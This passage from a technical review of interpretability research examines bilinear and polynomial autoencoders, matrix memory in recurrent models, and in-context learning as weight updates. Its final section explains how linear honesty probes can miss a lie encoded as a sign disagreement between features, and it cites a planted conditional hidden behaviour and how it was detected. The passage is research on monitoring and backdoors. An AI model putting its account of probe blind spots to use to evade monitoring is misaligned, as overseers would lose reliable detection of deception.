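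In five pretrained models, Ravfogel and colleagues could also decode answers linearly from the activation at the subject, most accurately about 50–80% of the way through the layers. On Wikipedia facts that three of the models could reproduce, the researchers' probes ranked the correct answer first 53–55% of the time, while always choosing the most common answer was correct 14–18% of the time. The layer-by-layer pattern suggests that a pretrained model assembles much of this information as it processes the subject's name. The researchers did not test whether these models use the information the way the small networks do.

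These probes also had an easier task than the maps in the small networks. The researchers held out subjects but not answers, and many people have the same occupation or country of birth, so a probe could learn a separate vector for each answer in each relation. A relation in which nearly every subject has its own answer, such as the CEO of a company, would be a better test of reuse. The linear maps of Hernandez and colleagues never exceeded 6% on that relation, although GPT-J could name 69 CEOs. Their other failures were mostly on relations whose answers are also names of people or companies. The model may decode such names over several layers, and a single map would then miss them even if the answer vectors were reusable.

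## Dictionaries of quadratic features

In the studies of binding and recall, researchers decided in advance which tags, positions or relations to look for. Dictionary methods are meant to find features without researchers specifying them first. Sparse autoencoders do this, but every atom they return is a vector, so they cannot show whether matrices would describe the activations better. Dooms and colleagues therefore developed *bilinear autoencoders*, whose atoms are symmetric matrices.

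### Rebuilding a matrix of products

A bilinear autoencoder reconstructs X = xxᵀ, the outer product of an activation x with itself, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs x. If x = (2, 1), then X has rows (4, 2) and (2, 1). Each atom Wᵢ is a symmetric matrix the same size as X, and its strength is the quadratic form zᵢ = xᵀWᵢx. The reconstruction is z₁W₁ + z₂W₂ + …, so the encoder and decoder use the same matrices.

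These matrices are large. The main experiments used the version of Qwen 3.5 with 0.8 billion parameters, whose activations have 1,024 entries, which gives X 524,800 distinct entries. Dooms and colleagues avoid writing X out by expanding the squared error into

Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ − 2Σᵢ zᵢ² + (x·x)²,

where Kᵢⱼ is the dot product of the flattened atoms Wᵢ and Wⱼ, which they calculate from the weights. With only 8,192 atoms, the autoencoder cannot reproduce every possible X and has to select patterns worth keeping. A penalty also pushes each atom to respond strongly to few tokens. It ignores the overall size of the responses, so training cannot satisfy it by shrinking them all, but it doesn't set the weak ones to exactly zero either.

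The researchers compute X from x, so it contains no new information, and the language model does not store it. A good reconstruction of X can show only that a limited set of matrices describes how the entries of x vary together, and is not evidence that the model stores matrices.

### Three hypotheses

Dooms and colleagues state three versions of the idea, from the loosest to the strictest:

- **Quadratic:** X is a sparse sum of symmetric matrices.
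- **Composite:** each of these matrices is a weighted sum of a few rank-one matrices wwᵀ, taken from a shared stock.
- **Atomic:** each of these matrices is a single wwᵀ.

They adopt these as working assumptions for building dictionaries, as they do with the linear representation hypothesis. The quadratic version does not contradict the linear one. If x = a + b, then

X = aaᵀ + bbᵀ + (abᵀ + baᵀ),

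which has one term for each feature and one for the pair. In general, 32 additive features give 32 terms of the first kind and 496 of the second. An activation that is a sparse sum of directions is therefore also a fairly sparse sum of symmetric matrices, provided that the dictionary has an atom for every pair.

Taken literally, the atomic version is much more demanding, because X always has rank one, while a sum of k matrices wwᵀ with linearly independent directions w has rank k. An exact sum can therefore use several atoms only if their directions are linearly dependent.

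### Strips, ellipses and hyperbolas

The shapes that these atoms detect are easiest to see in two dimensions. The table gives the responses of a vector atom and three matrix atoms. Suppose that an atom counts as active when its response is above 1:

| Input | Vector: x₁ | Atomic: x₁² | Composite: x₁² + 4x₂² | Composite: x₁² − x₂² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| (−2, 0) | −2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
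| (0, 2) | 0 | 0 | 16 | −4 |
| (2, 2) | 2 | 4 | 20 | 0 |
| (0.4, 0.2) | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.12 |

The vector atom is active to the right of the line x₁ = 1, and the atomic quadratic feature is active where x₁ < −1 or x₁ > 1. An atom with boundary x₁² + 4x₂² = 1 is active outside an ellipse that reaches 1 along the first axis and ½ along the second. An atom with boundary x₁² − x₂² = 1 is active to the left of a hyperbola's left branch and to the right of its right branch. Adding or subtracting squares gives new boundary shapes, while adding two vector atoms only gives another straight boundary.

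Dooms and colleagues describe the ellipse as a detector for two features together and the hyperbola as a detector for one without the other. The first description is imprecise, because the input (2, 0) activates the ellipse atom even though the second feature is absent. The product x₁x₂ is a better detector for the pair, and its boundary is also a hyperbola.

They also say that a circle needs only one composite atom of rank two. One such atom is enough to identify the plane that contains the circle, but not a position on the circle. The atom x₁² + x₂² responds equally at every point of a circle around the origin, so it could show that a text mentions a weekday but not which one. At angle θ, X is half the sum of three matrices: the identity, cos 2θ times the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, −1), and sin 2θ times the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). Reconstructing the position therefore takes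 three atoms. Alternatively, a researcher can use the composite atom to find the plane and then project the original activation onto it.

Even with three atoms, opposite points on the circle look identical, because x and −x give the same X. If the twelve months formed an even circle around the origin and the activation contained nothing else, January and July would be indistinguishable. Dooms and colleagues see an advantage in losing the sign, because a single quadratic atom can cover a concept that a network represents at both ends of a direction, while a sparse autoencoder needs two atoms. But in the small network of Elhage and colleagues, opposite ends of a direction represented different features. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (Dooms and Gauderis, 2025), an earlier workshop version, shows an atom with this problem. Words like "world" and "global" activate it on one side,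 and "believe", "think" and "feel" activate it on the other. Appending a constant 1 to x would restore the sign, since the products would then include x itself.

### The claim of exponential selectivity

A theorem by Dooms and colleagues appears to show that quadratic atoms have a huge advantage. They take a random unit vector x in *d* dimensions, a fixed unit vector w and a threshold τ between 0 and 1. The probability that (w·x)² exceeds τ, divided by the probability that w·x exceeds τ, falls exponentially as *d* grows. For τ = ½ and *d* = 1,024, their formula gives a ratio of about 10⁻⁵⁶.

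This gap comes from applying the same threshold to a number and to its square. For (w·x)² to exceed ½, the projection w·x must be above 0.71 or below −0.71, whereas the vector atom only needs a projection above 0.5. To make the comparison fair, the threshold for the square should be 0.25. The quadratic atom is then active exactly *twice* as often, because it also accepts projections below −0.5. (The stated rate is also inaccurate, because the proof uses a bell-curve approximation too far out in the tail. An exact calculation gives a ratio of roughly 10⁻⁹⁰ in this example, but the objection is the same.)

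Squaring makes a histogram of responses look sparser, since 0.5 becomes 0.25 and 0.05 becomes 0.0025. But apart from discarding the sign, it doesn't change how an atom ranks the inputs by response, so if a quadratic atom responds to only one concept, that selectivity must come from training.

### Results on Qwen 3.5

Dooms and colleagues trained all three kinds of dictionary on every second layer of Qwen 3.5. Quadratic atoms had the lowest reconstruction error, followed by composite atoms and then atomic ones. This order is almost guaranteed because each stricter kind is a special case of the next looser one.

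In the workshop version, 2,048 mixtures of products reconstructed X better than 16,384 separate products in all but the first layers of Qwen3-0.6B, although the mixing matrix doubled the number of weights.

The comparison with sparse autoencoders needs a correction because an error in x produces a larger error in xxᵀ. If the reconstruction has the right length and its relative squared error is *s*, the error in the product matrix is 2*s* − ½*s*², so an error of 0.10 becomes 0.195. After an exact version of this correction, bilinear autoencoders had lower errors than sparse autoencoders in most layers. Results on Gemma-3-1B were similar. On Llama-3.2-1B, which has activations twice as long, both methods did much worse with dictionaries of the same size.

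The corrected comparison still gives the bilinear autoencoders two advantages. They were trained to reconstruct xxᵀ and could use all 8,192 atoms for each token, while the baseline was trained to reconstruct x and could use only 32. When Dooms and Gauderis limited the number of active atoms, the bilinear autoencoders needed more than 500 to stay competitive. That may be reasonable, since 32 additive features produce 528 terms in xxᵀ, but it means the autoencoders do not describe each token with just a few patterns.

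The ranks of the atoms also depend on the constraints. In layer 18, five dimensions captured most composite atoms well, while unconstrained quadratic atoms mostly had full or nearly full rank. The composite dictionary allowed only 0.1% of the possible mixing weights to be nonzero, an average of about 16 products per atom, so low rank is partly an assumption of the method. The bilinear layers that Pearce and colleagues studied had no constraint forcing their eigenvalues to concentrate.

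### Shapes in the viewer

An interactive viewer shows all 8,192 composite atoms for this layer. For each atom it plots activations along the three eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Dooms and colleagues describe four patterns:

| Pattern | Examples |
|---|---|
| Line or cone | Particular years; the token "c" |
| Clusters | References to the USA, with a small cluster for each token in "U.S."; "said" in different contexts |
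| Interpolation | "drug", placed between coffee, smoking and alcohol; "de" in names, between the English "of" and unrelated uses of "de" |
| Opposite signs | "for" in "for example" and in other phrases; "in" before a time and before a place |

The plots are linear projections, so the visible structure is present in the activations. It is unclear how common this structure is. The examples in the table are selected, and the viewer is designed to show more of the tokens far from the origin, which can make the gaps between groups look emptier. In a less selective sample of six atoms, two were mainly linear and the others mostly showed clusters. Separate clusters alone are not evidence against the linear account, because each cluster could have its own direction.

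The October 2025 workshop version is worded more cautiously than the 2026 paper, though the two differ more in emphasis than in findings. In the workshop version, Dooms and Gauderis examined about 50 candidates and reported that most concepts were linear, with one or a few directions standing out from a cloud of weak activations. Roughly half showed some additional nonlinear structure, but they had chosen candidates whose products interacted strongly, so this fraction can't be applied to the whole dictionary. The 2026 paper calls multi-dimensional geometry prevalent but still describes the dominant concepts as often approximately linear.

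### Stable subspaces, unstable atoms

The learned dictionaries are more similar overall than atom by atom. When Dooms and colleagues changed only the strength of the sparsity penalty, the spaces of products that the autoencoders preserved agreed by more than 90% at similar levels of sparsity, but individual atoms agreed by only 15–50%, even when matched as well as possible. In the workshop version, the overall reconstructions remained more than 99% similar when the random seed changed.

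A small example shows how both can be true. One dictionary contains x₁² and x₂², and another contains x₁² + x₂² and x₁² − x₂². With suitable scaling, both reconstruct the same part of X, but the first detects two strips and the second detects a circle and a hyperbola. The data support the shared subspace, while the shapes depend on the dictionary. By Yao and colleagues' standard, a claim about the subspace is stronger than a picture of a single atom, which needs confirmation from other training runs.

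Dooms and colleagues did not test whether the language model uses any of these features. They say the most useful next step is to remove the features and observe the effect.

### Features with more than one dimension

A rival account explains curved shapes without matrix atoms. The activation is still a sum of features, but some of them, like the weekday circle, occupy a plane or a larger subspace. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) write this as x = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …, where each fᵢ is a low-dimensional vector and each Vᵢ maps it into activation space. Like Yao and colleagues, they regard such features as linear in a broad sense.

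This account needs a rule for deciding whether a plane holds one feature or two. Engels and colleagues call a feature *reducible* if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might be independent parts, and dog breeds might be parts that are never active together. A circle fits neither case, because knowing one coordinate narrows the other down to two values. Real data never meet the definition exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close a feature comes to it. They grouped the atoms of a GPT-2 sparse autoencoder by cosine similarity and found circles for days, months and years, which ranked 9th, 28th and 15th among 1,000 groups.

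Unlike the work on bilinear autoencoders, this study includes causal tests. The researchers asked models to complete sentences such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions right, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. The researchers then replaced the activation at the day or month with an average activation plus the point on the circle for a different day or month. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as copying the whole activation from another prompt. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 weekday and 10 month questions right, so finding such a shape in a model does not show that the model can compute with it.

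The weekday ring may also be less continuous than it looks. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved an early activation in Llama-3.1-8B steadily around the ring. The output changed little near each day and quickly between days. Engels and colleagues had found that phrases like "very early" shift a day towards its neighbour, which suggested that the ring might also encode the time of day. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shift but found that phrases like "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move along a direction outside the ring's plane changed it by one to two hours.

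When a sentence was ambiguous between two days, the activation moved along the line from one day's point towards the centre, rather than around the ring to the other day. This resembles seven ordinary directions with different strengths sharing a plane, like the five features in Elhage and colleagues' pentagon. However, weekdays are a difficult test case because the concept has only seven values. Part of the step pattern also came from the model's output scores for the day names.

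### Many atoms for one curve

If features can be curved, a sparse autoencoder may represent one feature with many atoms. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) study activations that are sums of points from several *manifolds*, which are smooth shapes such as curves and surfaces. They distinguish three outcomes. In *capture*, a small fixed group of atoms spans the subspace containing the shape. In *shattering*, different atoms cover separate pieces of the shape. In *dilution*, many overlapping atoms represent the shape together, and no compact group is enough.

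They tested this first on artificial data that combined 48 known shapes, a few at a time. Autoencoders captured the shapes best when allowed about four atoms per input, and more atoms led to dilution. All five types of sparse autoencoder they trained on Llama-3.1-8B were in the diluted regime. Among the atoms for calendar years, some responded to the final digit, and so were active once every ten years, while others responded to the decade.

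Dilution could explain why separate runs produce different dictionaries, since many sets of atoms can cover the same curve. Bhalla and colleagues recover the shapes by grouping atoms by whether they tend to be active together or exclude one another. On three known concepts, this worked better than the cosine similarity that Engels and colleagues used, because two atoms can belong to the same curve while pointing in very different directions. The method also found a new group related to measurement error and uncertainty in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues still consider such grouping unreliable because some atoms respond to several concepts.

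Composite atoms are meant to do this grouping during training. That could be a practical advantage, but it would not show that the model's features are quadratic, since both methods can find the same plane. A fair test would compare the planes the two methods find for a concept such as weekdays, and check which plane can be used to change the model's answers more reliably.

### Products in the decoder

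Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, put the products elsewhere. Their method finds the feature strengths z with the ordinary linear encoder of a sparse autoencoder, but reconstructs the activation as

b + Az + λ₂B(z ⊗ z) + λ₃Γ(z ⊗ z ⊗ z).

The first two terms are the usual sum of atoms. B adds a vector for each pair of active features, scaled by λ₂, and Γ adds one for each triple, scaled by λ₃. In one example, the features for "star" and "coffee" interact in a text about Starbucks. Bilinear autoencoders multiply entries of the activation, whereas PolySAE multiplies learned features. To limit the number of weights, it builds all the pair vectors from 64 or 128 shared products. The vector for the pair "cats" and "dogs" does not depend on their order, so the extra terms cannot show which word is the subject.

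Koromilas and colleagues compared PolySAE with ordinary sparse autoencoders in 12 combinations of language model and training method. Single-feature classifiers scored about 8 percentage points higher on average with PolySAE, but only about 3 points higher on average in Gemma-2-2B, the largest model. The reconstruction error was higher in seven combinations, equal in two and lower in three. Since setting λ₂ and λ₃ to zero gives an ordinary sparse autoencoder, useful products should have lowered the error. Either they explain little of the activation or training did not find them. The better classification scores show that the method improved the ordinary features, but they don't show that the activations contain products.

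Koromilas and colleagues also found almost no correlation between the strength of an interaction and how often its two features occurred together (0.06, against 0.82 for the covariance of ordinary features). Interaction strength therefore does not simply reflect co-occurrence counts, but random weights would also give a correlation near zero. As more direct support, a language model rated 12% of 70,000 interactions as closely matching the combined meaning of their features.

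The third is a steering experiment with 27 combined concepts. In one case, adding the features for "Canada" and "oil" led GPT-2 to mention the Keystone pipeline. Steering raised the target word's rank in 230 of 324 tests and lowered it in three, and it worked better than steering with ordinary sparse autoencoder features for 21 of the concepts. Koromilas and colleagues added only the sum of the two features' directions. They present the results as causal evidence for the interactions, but testing an interaction would require adding the pair's learned vector from B.

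## Recurrent memory and context as matrix updates

In the previous section, researchers computed the matrices xxᵀ from activations that the language model stores as vectors. Other networks build a matrix, keep it from one token to the next, and multiply it by a vector to retrieve information. Their architecture guarantees that they store a matrix, but it is less clear what training puts in it and whether outer products are good units for describing it.

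### From attention to a running matrix

An ordinary attention layer keeps the key and value of every earlier token, so its memory grows with the text. Suppose we remove the softmax. The output for a query q is then the sum of the values, each multiplied by its raw score: (k₁·q)v₁ + (k₂·q)v₂ + …. This equals

(v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …)q,

so the layer can add up the outer products and discard the separate keys and values. This design is *linear attention*. Its memory is a matrix S of fixed size. Each token changes S to S + vkᵀ, and a later token reads the memory by computing Sq.

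Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, showed that this is equivalent, apart from a normalization step, to a design from the early 1990s. In that design, a network with ordinary "slow" weights continually rewrites the "fast" weights of another network. S is a weight matrix that changes as the network reads its input. It is also a tensor product representation, with keys as roles and values as fillers, and reading from it is unbinding. The main difference from Smolensky's scheme is that the network learns the vectors. The division of S into rows affects the computation, because the model multiplies S by a query.

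In plain linear attention, a token's key and value are both linear functions of its activation x. Each write is therefore a linear function of xxᵀ, the same matrix that bilinear autoencoders reconstruct. So one write can connect Alice to France only if an earlier layer has already put information about Alice into the activation at "France".

### Two tokens with overlapping keys

Suppose this has happened, and the layer stores "Alice lives in France" and then "Bob lives in Thailand". The values are France = (1, 0) and Thailand = (0, 1). The keys, Alice = (1, 0) and Bob = (0.6, 0.8), overlap.

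Storing Alice's association gives the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0). Adding Bob's outer product causes the same interference as overlapping roles did, so Alice's key now returns (1, 0.6), which is France plus an unwanted 0.6 of Thailand. At most *d* keys with *d* entries can be mutually perpendicular, so Schlag and colleagues conclude that a layer storing more than *d* associations must make retrieval errors.

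They replaced simple addition with the *delta rule*, which checks the memory before writing to it. The layer reads out what S currently returns for the new key and writes only the difference from the new value:

S + β(v − Sk)kᵀ.

The network chooses the write strength β, between 0 and 1, for each token. With β = 1, the memory returns (0.6, 0) for Bob before the write. The difference from Thailand is (−0.6, 1), and the layer adds the outer product of this vector with Bob's key:

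| | Plain addition | Delta rule |
|---|---|---|
| Final matrix | rows (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) | rows (0.64, −0.48), (0.6, 0.8) |
| Read with Bob's key | (0.6, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Read with Alice's key | (1, 0.6) | (0.64, 0.6) |

The delta rule makes Bob's entry exact but Alice's less accurate. Writing Alice again would correct her entry and disturb Bob's, though each further write would multiply the remaining error by 0.6. The rule is most useful for replacing a stored value. If Alice moves to Thailand, plain addition returns the sum of both countries, (1, 1), for her key, while the delta rule returns only Thailand.

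*Gated DeltaNet*, a version in current use, also multiplies the old matrix by a number between 0 and 1 before each write, so that old information fades. *PACE* (2026) points out that each write still adds a single outer product.

### What trained models keep in the matrix

The Qwen3.5 language models use three Gated DeltaNet layers for every softmax attention layer. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) found that looking up values by key relies on the softmax layers in Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1, a similar hybrid, even though the recurrent memory is designed for this job. With the recurrent memory kept but the softmax layers' keys and values dropped, the models kept to the requested language, persona and tone but scored zero at reporting the value for a given key. When only the recurrent memory was dropped, the models lost the requested language,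 persona and tone.

Models with only recurrent layers can recall at least some stored values, so this division of labour comes from training both kinds of layer together. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) reports a compatible result for prompts that list eight key-value pairs. The ability to retrieve the right value appears abruptly at one softmax layer, and the linear layers help build the query. The example of names and countries above therefore illustrates the arithmetic well but may not reflect what Qwen's matrices contain.

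*SPARE* (2026) reports that the effective rank of these matrices can be much lower than the maximum and varies considerably between layers and heads. The architecture does not force the rank to be low, since a long text supplies more than enough outer products to reach full rank. Low rank could mean that the layer stores few things, or that many of its writes share a large common component.

### A dictionary of rank-one writes

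Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, tried to find features in these matrices with a sparse autoencoder whose atoms must each be an outer product vwᵀ, the same form as the model's own writes. The main experiments use Qwen3.5-0.8B, where each head's memory has 128 rows and 128 columns. A standard sparse autoencoder could learn from the flattened matrix, but its atoms would be arbitrary lists of 16,384 numbers.

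Such an atom takes 256 numbers, 64 times fewer than a flat one. The whole dictionary shrinks by less, because a dense encoder still needs 16,384 weights per atom. By Young's formulas, a dictionary of 2,048 atoms goes from about 67 million parameters to 34 million. A variant that computes each atom's strength as a bilinear form of S needs only 1.1 million. The rank-one atoms reconstructed the memory with errors 4–8% higher than flat atoms in layers 1 and 9, but 75% higher in layer 17.

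Young then tested whether an atom can stand in for one of the model's writes. At a token where the dictionary is active, the test removes the model's write, inserts the strongest atom at its learned strength and lets the model continue. The score is the KL divergence between the model's new and original next-token predictions, which is zero if they are identical. For comparison, Young also deleted the write without replacing it, and replaced it with a random rank-one matrix. These are the median divergences for one head in each of three layers:

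| Layer | Learned atom | Write deleted | Random matrix | Atom better than deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.07 | 2.82 | 3.58 | 93.9% |
| 9 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.02 | 91.2% |
| 17 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.43 | 92.3% |

The atom was better than deletion at 92.4% of the 4,851 positions. The 15 active heads in layer 9 scored between 83% and 93%, so the result doesn't depend on a lucky choice of head.

### Is beating deletion a demanding test?

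Deletion is a weak baseline because, measured by squared distance, a sufficiently small multiple of *any* matrix with a positive cosine to the write is closer to it than zero is. The better-aligned group of atoms in layer 9, which Young calls registers, has a typical cosine of only 0.26 with the model's writes. At the best strength, an atom with this cosine removes 0.26², or about 7%, of the squared distance. The random matrix is an even weaker baseline, because a random direction is almost perpendicular to the write and so mostly adds noise.

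The divergences show how much damage remains. In layers 1 and 17, the median with the atom is less than a third lower than with deletion. In layer 9 the atom does better, but it still changed the model's top prediction in about 40% of cases, compared with 63–70% for deletion. (The absolute sizes are hard to reconcile with another of Young's results. Deleting the writes at every register position in layer 9 raised the model's loss by only 0.005 bits per token, which is surprisingly little if deleting one write typically causes a divergence above 1.)

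Resemblance to the write doesn't explain the successes either. Atoms whose cosine with the write was near zero did better than deletion 89.0% of the time on average, and registers did so 91.4% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance. One atom with a cosine of about 0.01 succeeded in 94% of its positions at its learned strength, but when Young scaled it up to the size of the model's write, the divergence was 13 times higher than with deletion.

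Young's most informative control is a causal comparison with a flat dictionary. Young trained a flat sparse autoencoder on the same matrices, then replaced the model's write with the largest rank-one part of the autoencoder's reconstruction, scaled to the size of the write. In the main head, this replacement was better than deletion 91.36% of the time, compared with 91.25% for the rank-one dictionary. Requiring rank-one atoms therefore brought no causal advantage, even in the model whose writes match them most closely.

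Young attributes the tie to a single outer product that dominates the memory, so both methods find it. That suggests a less interesting explanation for the result of the replacement test. If most of a head's writes share a common part, any replacement containing that part could work better than deletion, even if it holds nothing specific to the current token. A stronger control would insert the head's average write, or its write from an unrelated token.

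Young also tried rank-two atoms. When the dictionary replaced the writes of all 16 heads in layer 9, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by 0.82% with rank-two atoms and 0.76% with rank-one atoms. The extra outer product made little difference, as one would expect when the model adds only one at a time, so the result provides little evidence about how many outer products a learned concept needs.

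### Predicting the effect of a write

If an atom εvwᵀ enters the memory, a later query q reads it out as ε(w·q)v. Young uses this to predict how much the write changes the model's score for a given next token:

change in score ≈ εG(w·q)(v·u).

Here u is the token's vector in the output layer, and G is the product of the forget gates since the write. The formula omits the delta rule's later corrections and assumes that the remaining layers roughly preserve v's direction.

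The median R² between predicted and measured changes was 0.98. According to the main text, the predictions used no fitted parameters, but the appendix describes fitting G as a separate number for each combination of prompt, atom and token. With that many fitted numbers, a high R² may show little more than that doubling a write doubles its effect.

In a separate test with 2,000 single writes, the formula was right 84.6% of the time about whether a token's score would rise or fall. It predicted the size of the change poorly, with a correlation of 0.16 and an R² of −0.06, which is slightly worse than always guessing the average change.

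Knowing the sign was enough for some edits. Young used the output weights to choose a direction favouring a particular token and wrote it into the memory at three consecutive positions, at three times the normal size. For tokens initially ranked between 100th and 1,000th, the share of continuations containing the token rose from 33.3% to 100%. Tokens with a much lower initial rank never appeared. The experiment shows that edits to a matrix memory can control a model's output, but it is not evidence for the learned atoms, because the direction did not come from the dictionary.

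### Where the method fails

The replacement test also worked on Mamba-2-370M, another recurrent model, where atoms were better than deletion at 88.1% of 2,500 positions. Young treats this model's writes as diagonal and gives the atoms a matching shape, so the result is stronger evidence for fitting the dictionary to the architecture than for rank-one atoms in particular. In a smaller test on the same head, the flat dictionary was 6.6 percentage points worse. The formula for token scores failed on Mamba-2, and the edits to generated text had no effect.

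On Qwen3.5-4B, atoms were better than deletion 48% of the time, no better than chance, even though its dictionary had a lower reconstruction error than the smaller model's. The typical cosine between registers and the model's writes also fell with model size, from 0.26 at 0.8 billion parameters to 0.15 at 4 billion and 0.09 at 27 billion.

The problem is clearer in a version of DeltaNet without the forget gate. Its best-aligned atoms had a cosine of 0.997 with the model's writes, yet replacement was again no better than chance. So a dictionary can match the writes or reconstruct the memory and still fail the causal test. A likely reason is that Young trained the dictionaries on the accumulated memory S, while the test replaces one new write. Without decay, S reflects the whole text so far, so an atom's strength in S need not match its strength in the latest write.

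Individual atoms also depend on the training run. When Young changed the random seed, the number of atoms of each type stayed similar, but fewer than 1% of the atoms had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.9. It is therefore risky to interpret a single atom as a feature of the model. The model does write outer products, and they are easy to compute, but there is not yet a reliable way to break them into features.

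### Context as a change to the weights

A standard transformer has no running matrix of this kind, but Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning without training* that a prompt affects the transformer's output exactly as a rank-one change to its weights would.

Consider one token, and let a be the attention layer's output for it without the rest of the prompt. With the prompt, the output is a + δ. Let W be the first matrix of the feed-forward layer that follows. To get the effect of the prompt without the prompt itself, we need a change ΔW such that (W + ΔW)a = W(a + δ). The smallest one is

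ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / (a·a),

which is an outer product.

For example, let W have rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), let a = (2, 0) and let δ = (0, 1). Then Wδ = (2, 1), and ΔW has rows (1, 0) and (0.5, 0). The patched matrix turns a into (4, 1), which is what the original matrix gives for a + δ = (2, 1).

The proof assumes that a is not zero and that the feed-forward layer starts by multiplying its input by a matrix. Its simplest form omits the skip connection, which carries activations around a layer. Including it requires also changing the bias that the block adds at the end. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extended the result to blocks with layer normalization. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) covered designs such as Gemma and Llama. In its experiments,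 Gemma 3 1B generated the same text without the prompt as with it when the patches were recalculated for every token.

### What the equivalence leaves open

The equivalence holds for any weights, including random ones, so it is not evidence about what a network has learned. For any nonzero vector a and any target vector, some rank-one matrix sends a to the target. The patch has rank one because it has to give the correct result for only one input.

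The update ΔW is also specific to that input. In the example, ΔW turns (0, 1) into zero, so it would give no information about the prompt to a token whose attention output is (0, 1). Dherin and colleagues state that the update depends on the token, and they call it implicit because the model never computes it. Goldwaser and colleagues add that infinitely many other updates would give the same output.

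The prompt's effect can be described more simply, and still exactly, as adding the vector δ to the feed-forward layer's input. Conversely, *Efficient LLM Adaptation with Forward-Only Passes* (2026) replaced trained weight updates with vectors added to the activations and got nearly identical accuracy. Matching outputs therefore do not show whether a model represents its context as a matrix or a vector.

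Linear attention is an example of what stronger evidence would look like, because the prompt contributes δ = Sq with the same matrix S for every query q. S is part of the model's computation and predicts the prompt's effect on queries the model has not yet received. In softmax attention, the weights depend nonlinearly on the query, so in general no single matrix gives the exact effect for every query.

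Dherin's group also describes the successive patches as steps of gradient descent, the usual method of training a network. They acknowledge that one can describe any series of additive updates this way. More substantively, in a transformer trained on linear regression, the implicit updates pointed in similar directions to the updates from fine-tuning the model on the same examples. This similarity doesn't follow from the algebra, but the experiment compares two ways of learning a task and doesn't show that the model stores a matrix.

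### One patch for many tokens

A fixed patch that works on new inputs would be a real empirical finding. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, looked for one in Gemma 3 1B. For each layer, they averaged δ over many tokens to get a "thought vector". They also used least squares to find the single "thought matrix" M that brings Ma closest to Wδ across those tokens. They then compared the patched model, without the instruction, with the original model and its full prompt:

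| Task | Full prompt | Patched model |
|---|---|---|
| Add or multiply numbers | 100% | 100% |
| Translate French to English | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Translate Spanish to English | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| Name a country's capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Look up one of 32 invented pairs | 100% | 91% |

So on several tasks, one fixed change to each layer can do most of what an instruction does. These scores measure the thought vector and the thought matrix together, so they don't show how much the matrix contributes. The model can already do arithmetic and translation, so a vector might be enough to indicate which task to perform.

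The invented pairs are a better test of storage because the patch has to supply the answers. Accuracy on these pairs dropped substantially when the questions had a different format from those used to compute the patch. A full matrix is so flexible that such overfitting is a serious risk. The 91% accuracy shows that Gemma's weights can hold 32 new pairs, which fine-tuning could also show, but not that Gemma holds them in a matrix when it reads them in a prompt.

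Patches that have to work for many inputs don't appear to be rank-one changes either. *Learn the Effects, Not the Examples* (2026) trained weight patches to replace the examples in a prompt, and found that the corrections were spread over different layers and directions within each matrix. In the unpatched model, softmax attention doesn't sum the outer products of the prompt's keys and values.

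## Consequences for probes, steering and feature audits

Safety researchers use probes to monitor models, steering vectors to change their behaviour and feature dictionaries to audit what they represent. Most of these tools read or add fixed directions. Even if every direction corresponds to a real feature, these tools could miss facts that depend on how features combine.

### A lie as a disagreement between signs

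Suppose that a feature x₁ is 1 when a model represents a statement as true and −1 when it represents it as false. Another feature, x₂, is 1 when the model is about to assert the statement and −1 when it is about to deny it. The model is honest when the signs agree and lying when they differ. In this table, a positive score means "honest":

| Belief x₁ | Answer x₂ | Honest? | Linear score x₁ + x₂ − 1 | Quadratic score x₁x₂ |
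|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | no | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | no | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | yes | −3 | 1 |

The quadratic probe gets all four cases right and the linear one gets three, which is the most any linear probe can get. If the score is w·x + b, the scores of the two honest cases add up to 2b because their x terms cancel, and the scores of the two lying cases add up to 2b for the same reason. A perfect linear probe would therefore need 2b to be both positive and negative.

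A high test score can hide this failure. The linear probe 1 − x₁ + x₂ is right except when the model asserts something it believes to be false. If such assertions make up 2% of the test examples, the probe gets all of them wrong and still scores 98%.

Many combinations are easier to detect than sign agreement. If two features are each 0 or 1, the linear score x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 is positive only when both are present. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a planted behaviour with this structure, in which the model favours left-leaning economic policies only when a prompt both claims a federal affiliation and asks for a policy position. The detection method flagged each condition as anomalous on its own, although neither alone reliably triggered the behaviour. With sign agreement, neither x₁ nor x₂ alone gives any information about honesty if the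 four cases in the table are equally common.

### When a linear probe is enough

The obvious reply is that a monitor doesn't have to combine the features if the model has already done so. For the four cases above, a layer that computes

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) − 1

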